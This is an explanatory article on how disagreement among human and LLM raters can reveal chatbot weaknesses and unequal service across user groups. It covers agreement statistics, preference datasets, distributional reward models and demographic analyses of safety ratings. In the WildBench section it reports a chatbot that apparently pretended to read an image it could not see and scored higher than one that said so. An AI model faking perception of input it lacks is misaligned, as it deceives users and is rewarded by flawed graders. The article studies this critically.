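# Using disagreement among evaluators to find model weaknesses and unequal quality of service

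## What disagreement among raters can and cannot show

Developers judge the quality of an AI system partly by showing its outputs to raters (or evaluators), who can be people or models. A language model in this role is called an LLM judge. Each thing a rater judges is called an item, which can be a reply, a conversation, an image, or a pair of replies from which the rater picks the better one. Several raters often judge the same item, and their ratings often differ. For decades, the usual practice was to take a majority vote and discard the rest. More recently, some researchers have kept every rating and used the disagreements to look for defects in the system, such as requests it handles badly or people it serves worse than others.

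Suppose a user asks a chatbot what to bring to a funeral, and it suggests white lilies, a card and dark clothes. Of ten people who rate the reply, five accept it and five reject it.

Some raters may have clicked without reading. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators give inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks, though carelessness may not explain all of that. The instructions may also have been vague about whether a "good" reply is correct, tactful or complete. Better instructions can remove a good deal of disagreement. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), an improved codebook cut crowd workers' disagreement over the same 20 texts from 0.862 to 0.631, on a scale from 0 to 1. The request is ambiguous too, since the user could be a guest or the bereaved,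 and could live in any country. Raters also have different tastes, and some will dislike a shopping list as an answer to a question about grief.

The remaining explanations concern the reply itself. A rater who has attended Jewish funerals knows that flowers are not customary there, but other raters may not. The reply may also work well for some users and badly for others. For example, a guest who follows its advice may wear black to a Hindu funeral where the mourners wear white. The tally is five to five in all these cases, so a developer cannot tell from the tally alone whether to replace a rater, rewrite the instructions or fix the chatbot.

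### Unequal service

A quality-of-service disparity exists when a system works less well for one group of users than for another, whatever the cause. The concept comes from research on fairness in machine learning. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) credits it to Kate Crawford, who gave a keynote on the harms of AI systems in 2017, and to later work by Blodgett. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) takes the term from Bird and colleagues and lists the effects on people who get the worse service: a feeling of not belonging, extra work, and the loss of the service or its benefits. Researchers distinguish quality-of-service disparities from allocation harm, where a system withholds a job or a loan, and from representational harm, where it stereotypes or demeans people.

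Definitions of quality-of-service harm vary in breadth. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to a software package for measuring gaps in service quality, counts any case in which a system works less well for one person than for another. It defines harm by the effect on people because prejudice in the training data, too few examples of some group and faults in the system itself are hard to tell apart and often occur together. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms* also requires the output to act out a harmful social hierarchy. Under that definition, a chatbot that gives poor advice to left-handed guitarists has a defect but does them no quality-of-service harm. The broader definition is more useful for finding weaknesses, since a developer can measure a gap before anyone knows its cause.

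The standard way to measure unequal quality of service is a disaggregated evaluation, which reports a system's results separately for each group instead of as one average. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) shows why the average is not enough. If 90 of 100 test cases come from group A and 10 from group B, a system that gets every group A case right and every group B case wrong scores 90%. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly requires clinical trials to report results by race, gender and age. The best-known example in AI is the Gender Shades study, which found that three commercial gender classifiers made more errors on women with darker skin than on women overall or on darker-skinned people overall. Another study found that five commercial speech recognisers had much higher word error rates for Black speakers than for white speakers.

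Such a table can show a gap but not its cause. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that face-recognition systems more often failed to match two photographs of the same person when that person was Asian, but noted that the time elapsed between the photographs might account for the difference. For this reason, Barocas and colleagues regard most of the famous disaggregated evaluations as exploratory.

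These studies could compare a speech recogniser's output with the words spoken. Advice about funerals has no equivalent reference, so the ratings have to serve as the standard, and the result depends partly on who the raters are.

### Users, subjects and raters

The people who use a system, the people its output is about and the people who rate it are easily confused. In speech recognition the confusion does little harm, because the speaker is usually both user and subject. In other systems, users and subjects can be different people. Barocas and colleagues describe a system that scored patients for admission to a programme of extra care and gave different risk scores to Black and white patients in comparable health. The patients were the subjects of this system but did not operate it. Similarly, when a user asks a chatbot for a joke about an ethnic group, the subjects are members of that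 group, who may never see the joke.

Raters may be neither a system's users nor the people it affects. Fleisig (2026) points out in *Responsible Language Model Design for Complex Populations* that crowd workers in general do not mirror either group, and that US workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, are whiter and younger than the country as a whole.

A group gap is the difference between two rater groups' average ratings of the same items, so it is a fact about raters. Suppose women object to a set of jokes about women more often than men do. If the women on the panel react as other women would, that is evidence about how the jokes treat women. It doesn't show whether women who use the chatbot get worse help with their tax returns. To learn that, a developer would need women's own requests and some judgment of how well the replies met them.

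### Entropy and Krippendorff's alpha

Two statistics turn up throughout this literature. Entropy describes the disagreement over a single item. If raters can choose among K labels, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of raters who chose each label, then the normalised version in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) is

H = −(1 / log K) × Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The result is 0 when all raters choose the same label and 1 when they divide equally among all the labels. With two labels, accept and object, a five-to-five split gives 1, an eight-to-two split gives 0.72 and a single objection among ten gives 0.47. *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (2025) also uses a cruder measure, dissensus, which is 1 minus the share of raters who chose the most common label. For the same splits, dissensus is 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1.

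Entropy estimated from a small panel tends to be too low. If exactly half of a population would object to a reply, the true entropy is 1 bit. A random panel of three will be unanimous a quarter of the time and score 0. Otherwise it will split two to one and score 0.92. The average across panels is about 0.69.

Krippendorff's alpha describes a whole set of items. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

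α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement that chance would produce. Perfect agreement gives 1, agreement at the level of chance gives 0, and raters who agree less often than chance get a negative value. In Krippendorff's smallest example, Meg and Owen each mark ten items 0 or 1. They match on six and differ on four, so Dₒ is 0.4. Together they have used fourteen 0s and six 1s. Two ratings drawn at random from those twenty would differ with probability 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19), or about 0.442, which is Dₑ. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.4 / 0.442, or 0.095. Six matches out of ten turn out to be hardly better than luck, because both raters mostly said 0.

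Alpha's correction for chance can also mislead. If two raters check 100 replies for safety and each objects to a different one, they agree on 98 replies, yet alpha is slightly below zero. In safety data, nearly all the labels are often the same, so *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports the plain percentage of matches next to alpha. Alpha also depends on the scale. Krippendorff calculates it for one set of ratings by four observers and gets 0.743 when any two different values count as equally far apart, but 0.849 when the values are treated as points on a numerical scale, because many of the differing ratings were close together.

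### Ten raters, four regions

Neither statistic uses any information about who the raters are, and a worked example shows how much that leaves out. Ten raters, five from group 1 and five from group 2, each accept or object to every reply. A region is a set of inputs that can be described in words, such as "questions about funerals", and it is a failure region if the system's outputs are worse there than elsewhere. The example has four regions, with ten replies in each.

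| Region | Objections per reply, group 1 / group 2 | Entropy | Alpha within the region | Average group gap | The truth about the replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 / 2 and 2 / 3 in turn | 1 | −0.1 | 0 | Adequate; the raters' tastes differ |
| B | 5 / 0 | 1 | −0.1 | 100 points | They fail group 1 |
| C | 5 / 5 | 0 | undefined | 0 | They fail everybody |
| D | 0 / 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 | They fail users who have nobody on the panel |

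Both statistics are the same for regions A and B. In each region, 25 of the 45 pairs of raters disagree about any given reply. This is slightly more disagreement than chance would produce, so alpha is small and negative. The regions differ in who objects. In region A, two raters from the same group give the same verdict 40% of the time and two raters from different groups 48% of the time, so group membership does not usefully predict verdicts. In region B the figures are 100% and 0%. The group association index, a statistic from work on chatbot safety, expresses this comparison of in-group and cross-group agreement as a single number.

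One reply with a five-to-nothing split would prove little. If five objections fell on the ten raters at random, all five would land in the same group about once in 126 replies, so a developer who checks a thousand replies with five objections each should expect around eight such splits by luck. Ten in a row on related questions would be hard to explain by luck. Even then, the splits might come from a moral or aesthetic standard that only one group holds, and the replies might be no less useful to that group. Region B is a failure because the example stipulates it, but in real data the same pattern would only be a reason to suspect one.

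The even panel also makes group 1's objection easier to recognize. If the group had only one seat in ten, its objection would produce an entropy of 0.47 and be indistinguishable from one careless rater's mistake.

Regions C and D have no disagreement at all. Alpha is undefined in each because identical ratings make the expected disagreement zero, and the formula divides by it. When the two regions are combined, alpha is a perfect 1, even though every one of the twenty replies fails somebody. Region C is still easy to find because its average approval is 0%. But no statistic computed from these ratings would reveal the problem in Region D. Only different raters, or a test that does not depend on raters' opinions, can expose it. This situation can easily arise. If the badly served users make up 5% of the population, a random panel of ten will include none of them about 60% of the time.

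### Disputed inputs and disputed outputs

Much of what researchers know about disagreement comes from labeling tasks, where annotators do the same job as the model, such as deciding whether a photographed face is sad. Their disagreement reflects the input. Raters who decide whether a reply is good are judging the model's work, so their disagreement depends on the request, the reply and the standard each rater applies. They can therefore disagree about a reply to a clear request, or all like a reply to a vague one, for instance if the model asks a sensible clarifying question.

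Disagreement among raters gives some warning of where models fail. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) studied how often commercial AI services fail on the same cases. One of their datasets, FER+, contains photographs of faces. Ten people labelled the emotion in each, and the majority label counts as correct. On about 6,400 of these images, services from Google, Microsoft and Face++ had error rates from 15.6% to 32.3%. All three were wrong on 6.6% of the images, roughly four times the 1.6% expected if their errors were independent. Both the services' error rates and the rate of shared failure rose as the annotators disagreed more.

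The three services failed on the same images more often than they would have if their errors were independent. This held at every level of annotator disagreement, from unanimity to images where half the annotators rejected the majority label. All three services misread some faces that most or all annotators found clear. The difference between observed and expected shared failures grew with disagreement, but the ratio between them was largest where disagreement was low. A developer who checks only disputed images will find more errors per hour but miss those on easy images, which are the hardest to excuse.

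Part of the rise probably comes from the scoring. If six annotators see fear in a face and four see surprise, a service that answers "surprise" is marked wrong even though four of the ten annotators agree with it. Toups and colleagues also analysed a dataset without this problem, 656 photographs of skin lesions that had been diagnosed by biopsy. Two board-certified dermatologists judged each lesion malignant or benign. They were both right on 356 images and both wrong on 155. Because there were only two possible answers, they gave the same answer whenever both were wrong. They therefore agreed on 511 images and were wrong on about 30% of those. This shows that experts can agree and still be wrong, though two doctors are too few to estimate how often that happens among dermatologists in general.

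When raters judge model outputs, differences in their standards are a further source of variation. In *Using Model Disagreement to Identify Unstable Regions in MT Evaluation*, Iakivchuk (2026) looked for such differences in 34,192 machine-translated passages that professional evaluators had graded as having no error, a minor error or a major error. Iakivchuk trained a language model to predict the grades, split new passages into those it predicted correctly and those it got wrong, and trained a new model on each group. On unseen passages, the model trained on the correctly predicted group was right 91% of the time for that group and 21% for the other. The model trained on the wrongly predicted group was right 53% of the time for its own group and 15% for the other. Iakivchuk concludes that the passages the first model got wrong are mostly not harder to grade, and that the grades reflect competing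 ideas of how serious an error is.

The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it than the results make it appear. The second pile was built to contain only passages whose grade differs from the original model's prediction. A model trained on it can learn to avoid the original model's predictions, which guarantees that it fails on the first pile. Random grading mistakes could produce much the same pattern. The experiment also measures disagreement between a model and a reference grade, not among several people grading the same passage. A stronger test would give the same translations to evaluators whose severity is known and varies.

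### From noise to signal

In 1979 Dawid and Skene formalized the older view of disagreement, which treats it as annotator error. Their method assumes each item has one true label, which nobody observes, and estimates that label together with each annotator's error rate. Xu and Jurgens place it at the start of a long family of models in which disagreement reflects the unreliability of annotators. Krippendorff's alpha is based on the same view. It measures how far one can trust a set of labels, and lower agreement means the labels are less trustworthy.

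Doubts that each item has a single true label grew during the 2010s. Aroyo and Welty argued against the idea for crowdsourced labels in 2015. In 2019 Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found lasting disagreement in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, even though the task seems to leave little room for opinion. In 2021 Basile and colleagues described a "perspectivist turn" towards treating differences between annotators as information about their perspectives, and in 2022 Plank showed how widespread such variation is in language data. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) describes the perspectivist view as established for subjective tasks.

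Fleisig gives the clearest account of the harm done by the old practice. Statisticians call an estimate biased when it is off target on average. If the target is the panel's own mean, anyone who disagrees with the panel is biased by definition, and can then easily be treated as prejudiced or incompetent. But the dissenter may be the only rater who belongs to the group that a remark insults, and so may understand it best. In 2023 work that forms part of the dissertation, Fleisig and colleagues built a model to predict how members of the targeted group would rate an offensive text, so that moderators could see when the majority had outvoted that group. The model predicted those ratings 22% better than a baseline that did not model annotators individually.

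The newer view can also lead to error if researchers assume that demographic groups explain all the disagreement that carelessness does not. Fleisig cites a study of hate-speech labels in which gender, age, education and sexual orientation did not predict disagreement well when each was modelled alone. Xu and Jurgens find that, across the field, identity matters for toxicity and other socially charged judgments, but much less consistently for tasks such as rating how similar two words are.

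## Preference pairs: why raters choose different replies

Developers collect much of their human feedback on chatbots as preference pairs, where a rater picks the better of two replies to the same request. Most requests are everyday ones, so the reasons raters disagree are less obvious than with hate speech. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for these reasons in two datasets whose earlier releases had merged the individual votes.

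MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four raters. Raters choose a reply or declare a tie, and say whether their preference is slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five raters who score both replies from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues converted these scores into preferences by subtraction, counting a difference of 1 as slight and 2 or more as significant. They called a pair divergent if raters favoured different replies and at least one rater had a significant preference. About 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divergent.

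The rule is lenient because one mild dissenter is enough for a pair to qualify if another rater has a strong preference. Fewer pairs have significant preferences on both sides: 11% in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues read 100 divergent pairs from each dataset and sorted the apparent reasons into ten causes, in four classes.

| Class | Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
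|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecification | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one reply describes itself and the other prints a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | A numbered list or headings for a comparison of two hot pots | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
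| | Complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat, only one of which brings in the Copenhagen interpretation | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | One reply rejects physical discipline for pets and the other suggests acceptable forms | 16% | 0% |
| | Capabilities | One reply says it cannot evaluate a garbled sum and the other guesses at its meaning | 4% | 4% |
| | Comply or refuse | A request for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
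| | Refuse or refuse | Two ways of rejecting a prejudiced question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations, degenerate outputs and other errors | A reply offers the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds primes, for a different problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to about 160% because a pair can have more than one cause, and the average pair has about 1.6. Classifying the causes involves judgment. When three authors independently labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset, their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2, with partial credit for overlapping sets of causes. The samples are so small that a figure like 38% could easily be off by ten percentage points. The percentages also depend on the mix of requests. MultiPref takes some of its prompts from an Anthropic dataset about harmlessness, which probably explains why it has so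 many disputes over refusals.

In most disputed pairs, the authors saw no clear model error. A developer who reviews the most disputed outputs first will find some defects, but also unclear requests and many differences of taste. The error figures may be somewhat low because errors can be hard to spot. For example, if three raters accept a wrong proof and one rejects it, the dissenter may be the only one who checked it.

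The figures for style are more doubtful. Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes of disagreement from the replies instead of asking the raters. They also coded only pairs on which raters disagreed. Almost any two replies differ in length, so these frequencies don't show whether length differences are more common in those pairs than in pairs on which everyone agreed.

MultiPref raters also compared the replies on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) used these scores to predict each rater's overall choice when one reply was at least as good on all three criteria and better on at least one. Across the same 2,707 choices, predictions from the rater's own scores were wrong 0.6% of the time, while predictions from the other three raters' average scores were wrong 28.8% of the time. Much of the disagreement therefore exists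 before anyone has to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness, because raters already differ about which reply is more helpful. Some raters may also pick a favourite first and then score it generously.

### How much of it is noise

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disputes come from raters' individual preferences rather than their errors. Their taxonomy makes this plausible but cannot prove it, because the text of the replies does not show whether a rater voted carelessly.

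One way to estimate the noise is to see how often raters contradict themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people rated pairs of replies to their own ChatGPT queries, then rated 75 of the pairs again three days later. They favoured the same reply 68% of the time, or 74% when their first preference was strong. A rater who has a settled favourite in each pair but picks the other reply one time in five would also repeat their choice 68% of the time. Four such raters with the same favourites would still split on 59% of pairs, more than the 39% in MultiPref. The comparison is rough, since the pairs were different and Zhang and colleagues left out disputes in which nobody felt strongly, but noise alone could produce a great deal of disagreement.

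Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous single votes on a pair cannot settle the question. Suppose the votes divide equally between replies A and B. Perhaps half the raters always prefer A and half always prefer B, or perhaps every rater is flipping a coin. Repeat ratings tell these cases apart, because

D(different raters) − D(same rater) = τ / 2

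Each D is the probability that two votes on the pair disagree. τ is the variance between raters' long-run average votes, counting a vote for A as +1 and a vote for B as −1. If raters flip coins, or if they have fixed favourites that are evenly split between A and B, two different raters disagree half the time. Coin-flippers also disagree with themselves half the time, so τ is 0. Raters with fixed favourites never disagree with themselves, so τ is 1. The formula assumes that raters do not remember and repeat their first answer. A third possibility is that raters have no preference but the form forces them to choose, which an option to abstain would reveal.

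Noise also doesn't always average out. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that one rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In a second dataset, where people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, the more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher on average than the other half. Excluding the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the 13-point gap may be a ceiling effect, since someone who gives nearly everything 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

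Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that good rating practice can prevent some of the noise in raters' disagreement. They treat disagreement as a mistake to remove when a task has one observable answer, such as a word count, but expect some of it to be informative when the task draws on raters' beliefs and experience. They recommend clear instructions, practice rounds, short tasks, and a pilot study in which researchers check whether a clearer task would resolve each dispute. They also warn against overly rigid rules, citing a study in which researchers who focused on high agreement ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same violence category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

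Kraus and Kroll's case study illustrates these practices but does not test whether they reduce noise. Two filters for a company's chatbot disagreed about which questions were too controversial to pass on. Kraus and Kroll took 50 of the disputed questions and asked people whether each one called for a subjective or value-based answer. They showed participants an example and a practice question first, and excluded six who failed an attention check, which left 80. Each question received about 16 ratings, and alpha was 0.21. Participants still disagreed considerably after this careful preparation, as one would expect with contentious questions, but the study had no unprepared group for comparison. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* offers better evidence that annotation practice matters, because its improved codebook reduced disagreement over the same texts.

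### When length and complexity are service failures

Verbosity and complexity can affect how useful a reply is to different users, even though the taxonomy classes them as style. Zhang and colleagues describe disputes over complexity as disputes over replies that suit users with different backgrounds and goals. For example, an explanation of Schrödinger's cat that relies on the Copenhagen interpretation may be useless to a newcomer. If newcomers consistently cannot follow the replies they get, or experts learn nothing from the replies they get, that is a quality-of-service disparity. The same applies to length, and the groups could also be people of different ages.

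Some evidence suggests that chatbots misjudge how complex their replies should be. In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026), 13 of 16 participants found an ordinary chatbot's replies inconsistent in complexity, sometimes with too much information or jargon and sometimes with too little. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) reports lower satisfaction in conversations where the chatbot underestimated the user's expertise. The relationship was clear but weak, explaining about 3% of the variation in satisfaction.

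*Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) compared a standard assistant with one that adapted its replies to the user's expertise. The average rating for how well replies matched the user's level barely changed, from 3.00 to 2.92. But experts found the adapted replies better matched, while non-experts preferred the standard ones. On a panel that mixed the two groups, this disagreement would look like a difference of taste, but the authors suspect that the replies meant for non-experts still contained advanced terms.

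MultiPref allows a partial check on whether disputes follow expertise, because two of the four raters on each pair were screened experts and two were ordinary crowd workers. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, examined the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers did too, and found that the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of them. That alone does not show a difference between the groups, since a third of all two-to-two splits would divide experts from crowd workers by chance. Across the whole dataset, the two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of pairs, so expertise does not explain most of the disagreement. The comparison also covers only the raters' expertise, which may differ from that of the person who typed the request.

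### Why reward models and LLM judges name a clear winner

The dispute usually disappears when developers put the votes to use. A reward model takes a request and a reply and gives the reply a score, and developers train chatbots to produce replies that score highly. In the common Bradley–Terry version, the scores of two replies give the probability that a rater prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

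When a reward model scores two replies equally, it gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. Developers usually train the model on the majority vote, which gives a three-to-one split the same label as a unanimous vote. Training on every vote keeps the minority votes in the data, but Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way still distinguished disputed pairs from agreed ones no better than chance.

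They also trained a model to predict HelpSteer2's merged 1-to-5 scores. Its scores for the two replies differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner, and by 0.86 when most raters judged the replies tied. When raters strongly preferred opposite replies, the average difference was 1.34, closer to the figure for a clear win than for a tie. A chatbot trained on such scores learns to give the replies that one group of raters prefers.

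LLM judges showed the same pattern. With the instructions from the Arena-Hard benchmark, a judge named a winner on 73% of the MultiPref pairs on which raters agreed, 76% of those on which raters strongly preferred opposite replies, and only 43% of those that most raters considered tied.

Newer LLM judges can withhold a verdict when given an explicit rule for doing so. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI model, pairs in which each reply met some criteria that the other failed, and did not say which criteria mattered more. The model picked a winner in 44% of 400 trials, usually without stating what trade-off it had made. When told to withhold a verdict in such cases, it picked none. The rule worked less well on real MultiPref pairs where all four raters agreed that each reply was better in some respect. The model still picked a winner in 16 of 45 trials, because it had scored one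 reply at least as high as the other on every criterion. A judge's choice may also match one group's preferences more closely than another's. Jha found that three other LLM judges agreed with the crowd workers' majority more often than with the experts', by 4 to 7 percentage points.

### Predicting the split

Zhang and colleagues' alternative is a distributional reward model, which predicts how raters' scores will spread. In one version, every reply has a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ. The difference between two replies then follows a normal distribution with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance

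σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

where ρ allows for the fact that raters tend to give similar replies similar scores. A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Training adjusts the model until these predicted shares match the raters' votes.

Suppose two replies have the same mean. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.4, the model predicts that 79% of raters will call a tie. If it is 2, the model predicts 20% ties and 45% significant preferences, split equally between the replies. A Bradley–Terry model would give each reply a 50% chance of being preferred in both cases.

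A second version predicts what share of raters will give a reply each score from 1 to 5. It then multiplies the predicted shares of 1s and 5s to get a dispute score, which is high when many raters are expected to give the reply a 1 and many others a 5.

Zhang and colleagues compared the models using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen disputed pair as more disputed than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Guessing gives 0.5. On MultiPref, a standard Bradley–Terry model scored 0.458 and the mean-and-variance model 0.615. On HelpSteer2, a Bradley–Terry model trained on all votes scored 0.489 and the model that predicts shares 0.648. The mean-and-variance model predicted which reply raters preferred as well as the standard model did, while the model that predicts shares lost about two percentage points. Even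 the best model orders the two pairs wrongly about a third of the time, so it is accurate enough to decide which pairs to read first but too unreliable to replace raters.

A normal distribution also has only one peak, so it fits raters who vary around a shared opinion better than raters split into two camps. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) reports that models often underestimate disagreement on items that divide raters into opposing camps. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, avoid this restriction with a model that generates many possible scores for a reply, which can form a distribution of any shape. The distributions had more peaks as human disagreement grew.

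LLM judges can learn to predict a split too. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained judges to estimate what share of people would prefer the second reply. Training reduced one model's mean squared error from 0.126 to 0.076, though rescaling the untrained model's confidence reduced it to 0.084. The "people" were another language model playing randomly chosen personas, so these results don't show whether the estimates match real people's votes. The same limitation applies to panels of LLM judges.

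### Benchmark items that punish refusals and questions

Zhang and colleagues used their model to look for unfair items in WildBench, a benchmark in which an LLM judge scores replies to real users' requests. They had reason to expect some because, on disputed MultiPref pairs where one reply complied and the other refused, an LLM judge had chosen the complying reply 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. On a separate set of ambiguous requests, the average score was 8.48 out of 10 for replies that covered several interpretations and 6.94 for replies that asked the user to clarify.

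They ran the model that predicts shares on replies from WildBench's five top-ranked chatbots, averaged the five dispute scores for each prompt, and read the 50 most disputed prompts. In 21 of them, some chatbots complied and others refused, and the benchmark's judge preferred the complying reply every time. Another 8 prompts were ambiguous. A chatbot asked for clarification on 6 of them and lost on 5 of those 6.

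In one case, a user pasted a link to a picture of an integral and asked for a solution by three methods. One chatbot thanked the user for the image, began to solve the integral and scored 8. Another said it could not view images, asked the user to type out the integral and scored 3. If the first chatbot had only the link, as seems likely, the benchmark gave it the higher score for making up a problem.

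A low score for a refusal is sometimes fair, though. Another of the most disputed prompts asked for a mature story about a fight between two video-game characters. One chatbot wrote it and scored 8, and another declined and scored 4. A user with a harmless request might well call that refusal a defect. Zhang and colleagues did not report how many such conflicts 50 random prompts would have contained, so it is hard to say how much the model's ranking helped.

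They recommend removing disputed prompts from general benchmarks, which makes sense if the aim is to rank chatbots fairly. A developer looking for weaknesses would do better to move those prompts to a separate test with a written policy for each type of request. The integral would then be an easy case, since a chatbot that cannot see a picture should say so.

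## Chatbot safety: testing whether disagreement follows demographic groups

With four raters per item, a developer cannot tell whether people disagree as groups or only as individuals. To test this for chatbot safety, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, asked one large panel to rate every conversation in a collection. DICES-350, the part with the most balanced panel, contains 350 conversations with a Google chatbot, each at most five turns long. The people who talked to the chatbot were told to provoke unsafe or undesirable replies, and the researchers chose the sample so that about half the conversations already had an unsafe label. About 22% of the conversations concern race and 14% politics. The raters read the conversations but did not take part in them, so their ratings show how people judge a chatbot under provocation, not how well it serves them.

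All 123 raters lived in the United States, and each judged all 350 conversations. Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers in twelve groups, formed by crossing three age bands with four racial or ethnic categories. They then dropped 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 raters were 57 women and 47 men. Twenty-five were White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial.

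Raters answered 16 safety questions about the chatbot's last reply. The questions covered harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of policy, such as promoting a brand. Aroyo and colleagues merged each rater's answers into one verdict on the conversation. The verdict was unsafe if any answer was "yes", unsure if there was no "yes" but at least one "unsure", and safe only if every answer was "no". Just over 60% of the resulting 36,400 verdicts were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

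Under this aggregation rule, a rater who ticks "yes" by mistake on 1% of the questions will call about 15% of harmless conversations unsafe. The rule also counts two raters as agreeing when one objects to a medical falsehood and the other to an insult.

Google's safety experts also labelled the conversations, and they disagreed with the panel's majority on 34% of them. On 30% of all conversations, the experts said unsafe and the majority said safe. The experts also write the company's rating guidelines, so their labels partly reflect policy. Even so, a reply that most of the 104 panel members rate safe may still be harmful.

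### A gap on one conversation

In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) describe a conversation in which a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when the user returned. Of the 104 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters.

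The gap may well reflect the history of racist violence in the United States, but it could also be due to chance. Randomly reassigning the same verdicts among the Black and White raters would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in 40, so anyone who searches 350 conversations for gaps will find several by chance.

### The group association index

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2024), in *GRASP*, tested for group differences across all 350 conversations at once. For each group, they first calculated in-group agreement, which is Krippendorff's alpha for the group's members alone. They then calculated cross-group agreement with a similar formula, in which every pair consists of one member and one outsider. The group association index is the ratio of the two:

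index = in-group agreement / cross-group agreement

An index of 1 means that two members of a group agree as much as a member and an outsider do. For the nine White men on the panel, the index is 0.218 / 0.173 = 1.26, so they agreed with one another more than with outsiders. For the nine Asian women, it is 0.073 / 0.134 = 0.54, so they agreed with one another less than with outsiders, the opposite of what a shared perspective would produce.

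Prabhakaran and colleagues used a permutation test to check whether such values could be due to chance. Many standard tests assume that ratings are independent, but these were not, since each rater supplied 350 verdicts and each conversation received 104. The permutation test keeps each rater's verdicts together and shuffles only the demographic profiles, so after a shuffle the "White men" are nine people drawn at random from the panel. The researchers recalculated the index after each of many shuffles and counted how often a random group had a more extreme value than the real one. If 2% of the random groups had an index above 1.26, for example, the p-value would be 0.02.

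The test is more lenient than it looks because Prabhakaran and colleagues count only random groups on the same side of the median as the real value, so the result determines which side they examine. About one test in ten will therefore give a p-value below 0.05 when group membership makes no difference.

### Few results survive correction

Prabhakaran and colleagues tested age, gender and race separately, then combinations of race and gender. An appendix to the preprint, *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023), lists all 20 groups. These are some of them:

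| Group | Raters | In-group agreement | Cross-group agreement | Index | Significant index? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 | Yes, even after correction |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 | Only before correction |
| All Latine raters | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 | Only before correction |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 | Only before correction |
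| All men | 47 | 0.187 | 0.175 | 1.07 | No |
| All women | 57 | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.92 | No |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 | Only before correction |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 | Only before correction |
| Multiracial women | 4 | 0.041 | 0.131 | 0.31 | No |

Neither age nor gender had a significant effect alone, but gender mattered in combination with race. White men were unusually cohesive and White women unusually divided, so both patterns largely disappeared when White raters were treated as one group. Multiracial women had the most extreme index, but there were only four of them, and four raters chosen at random often produce a value that low.

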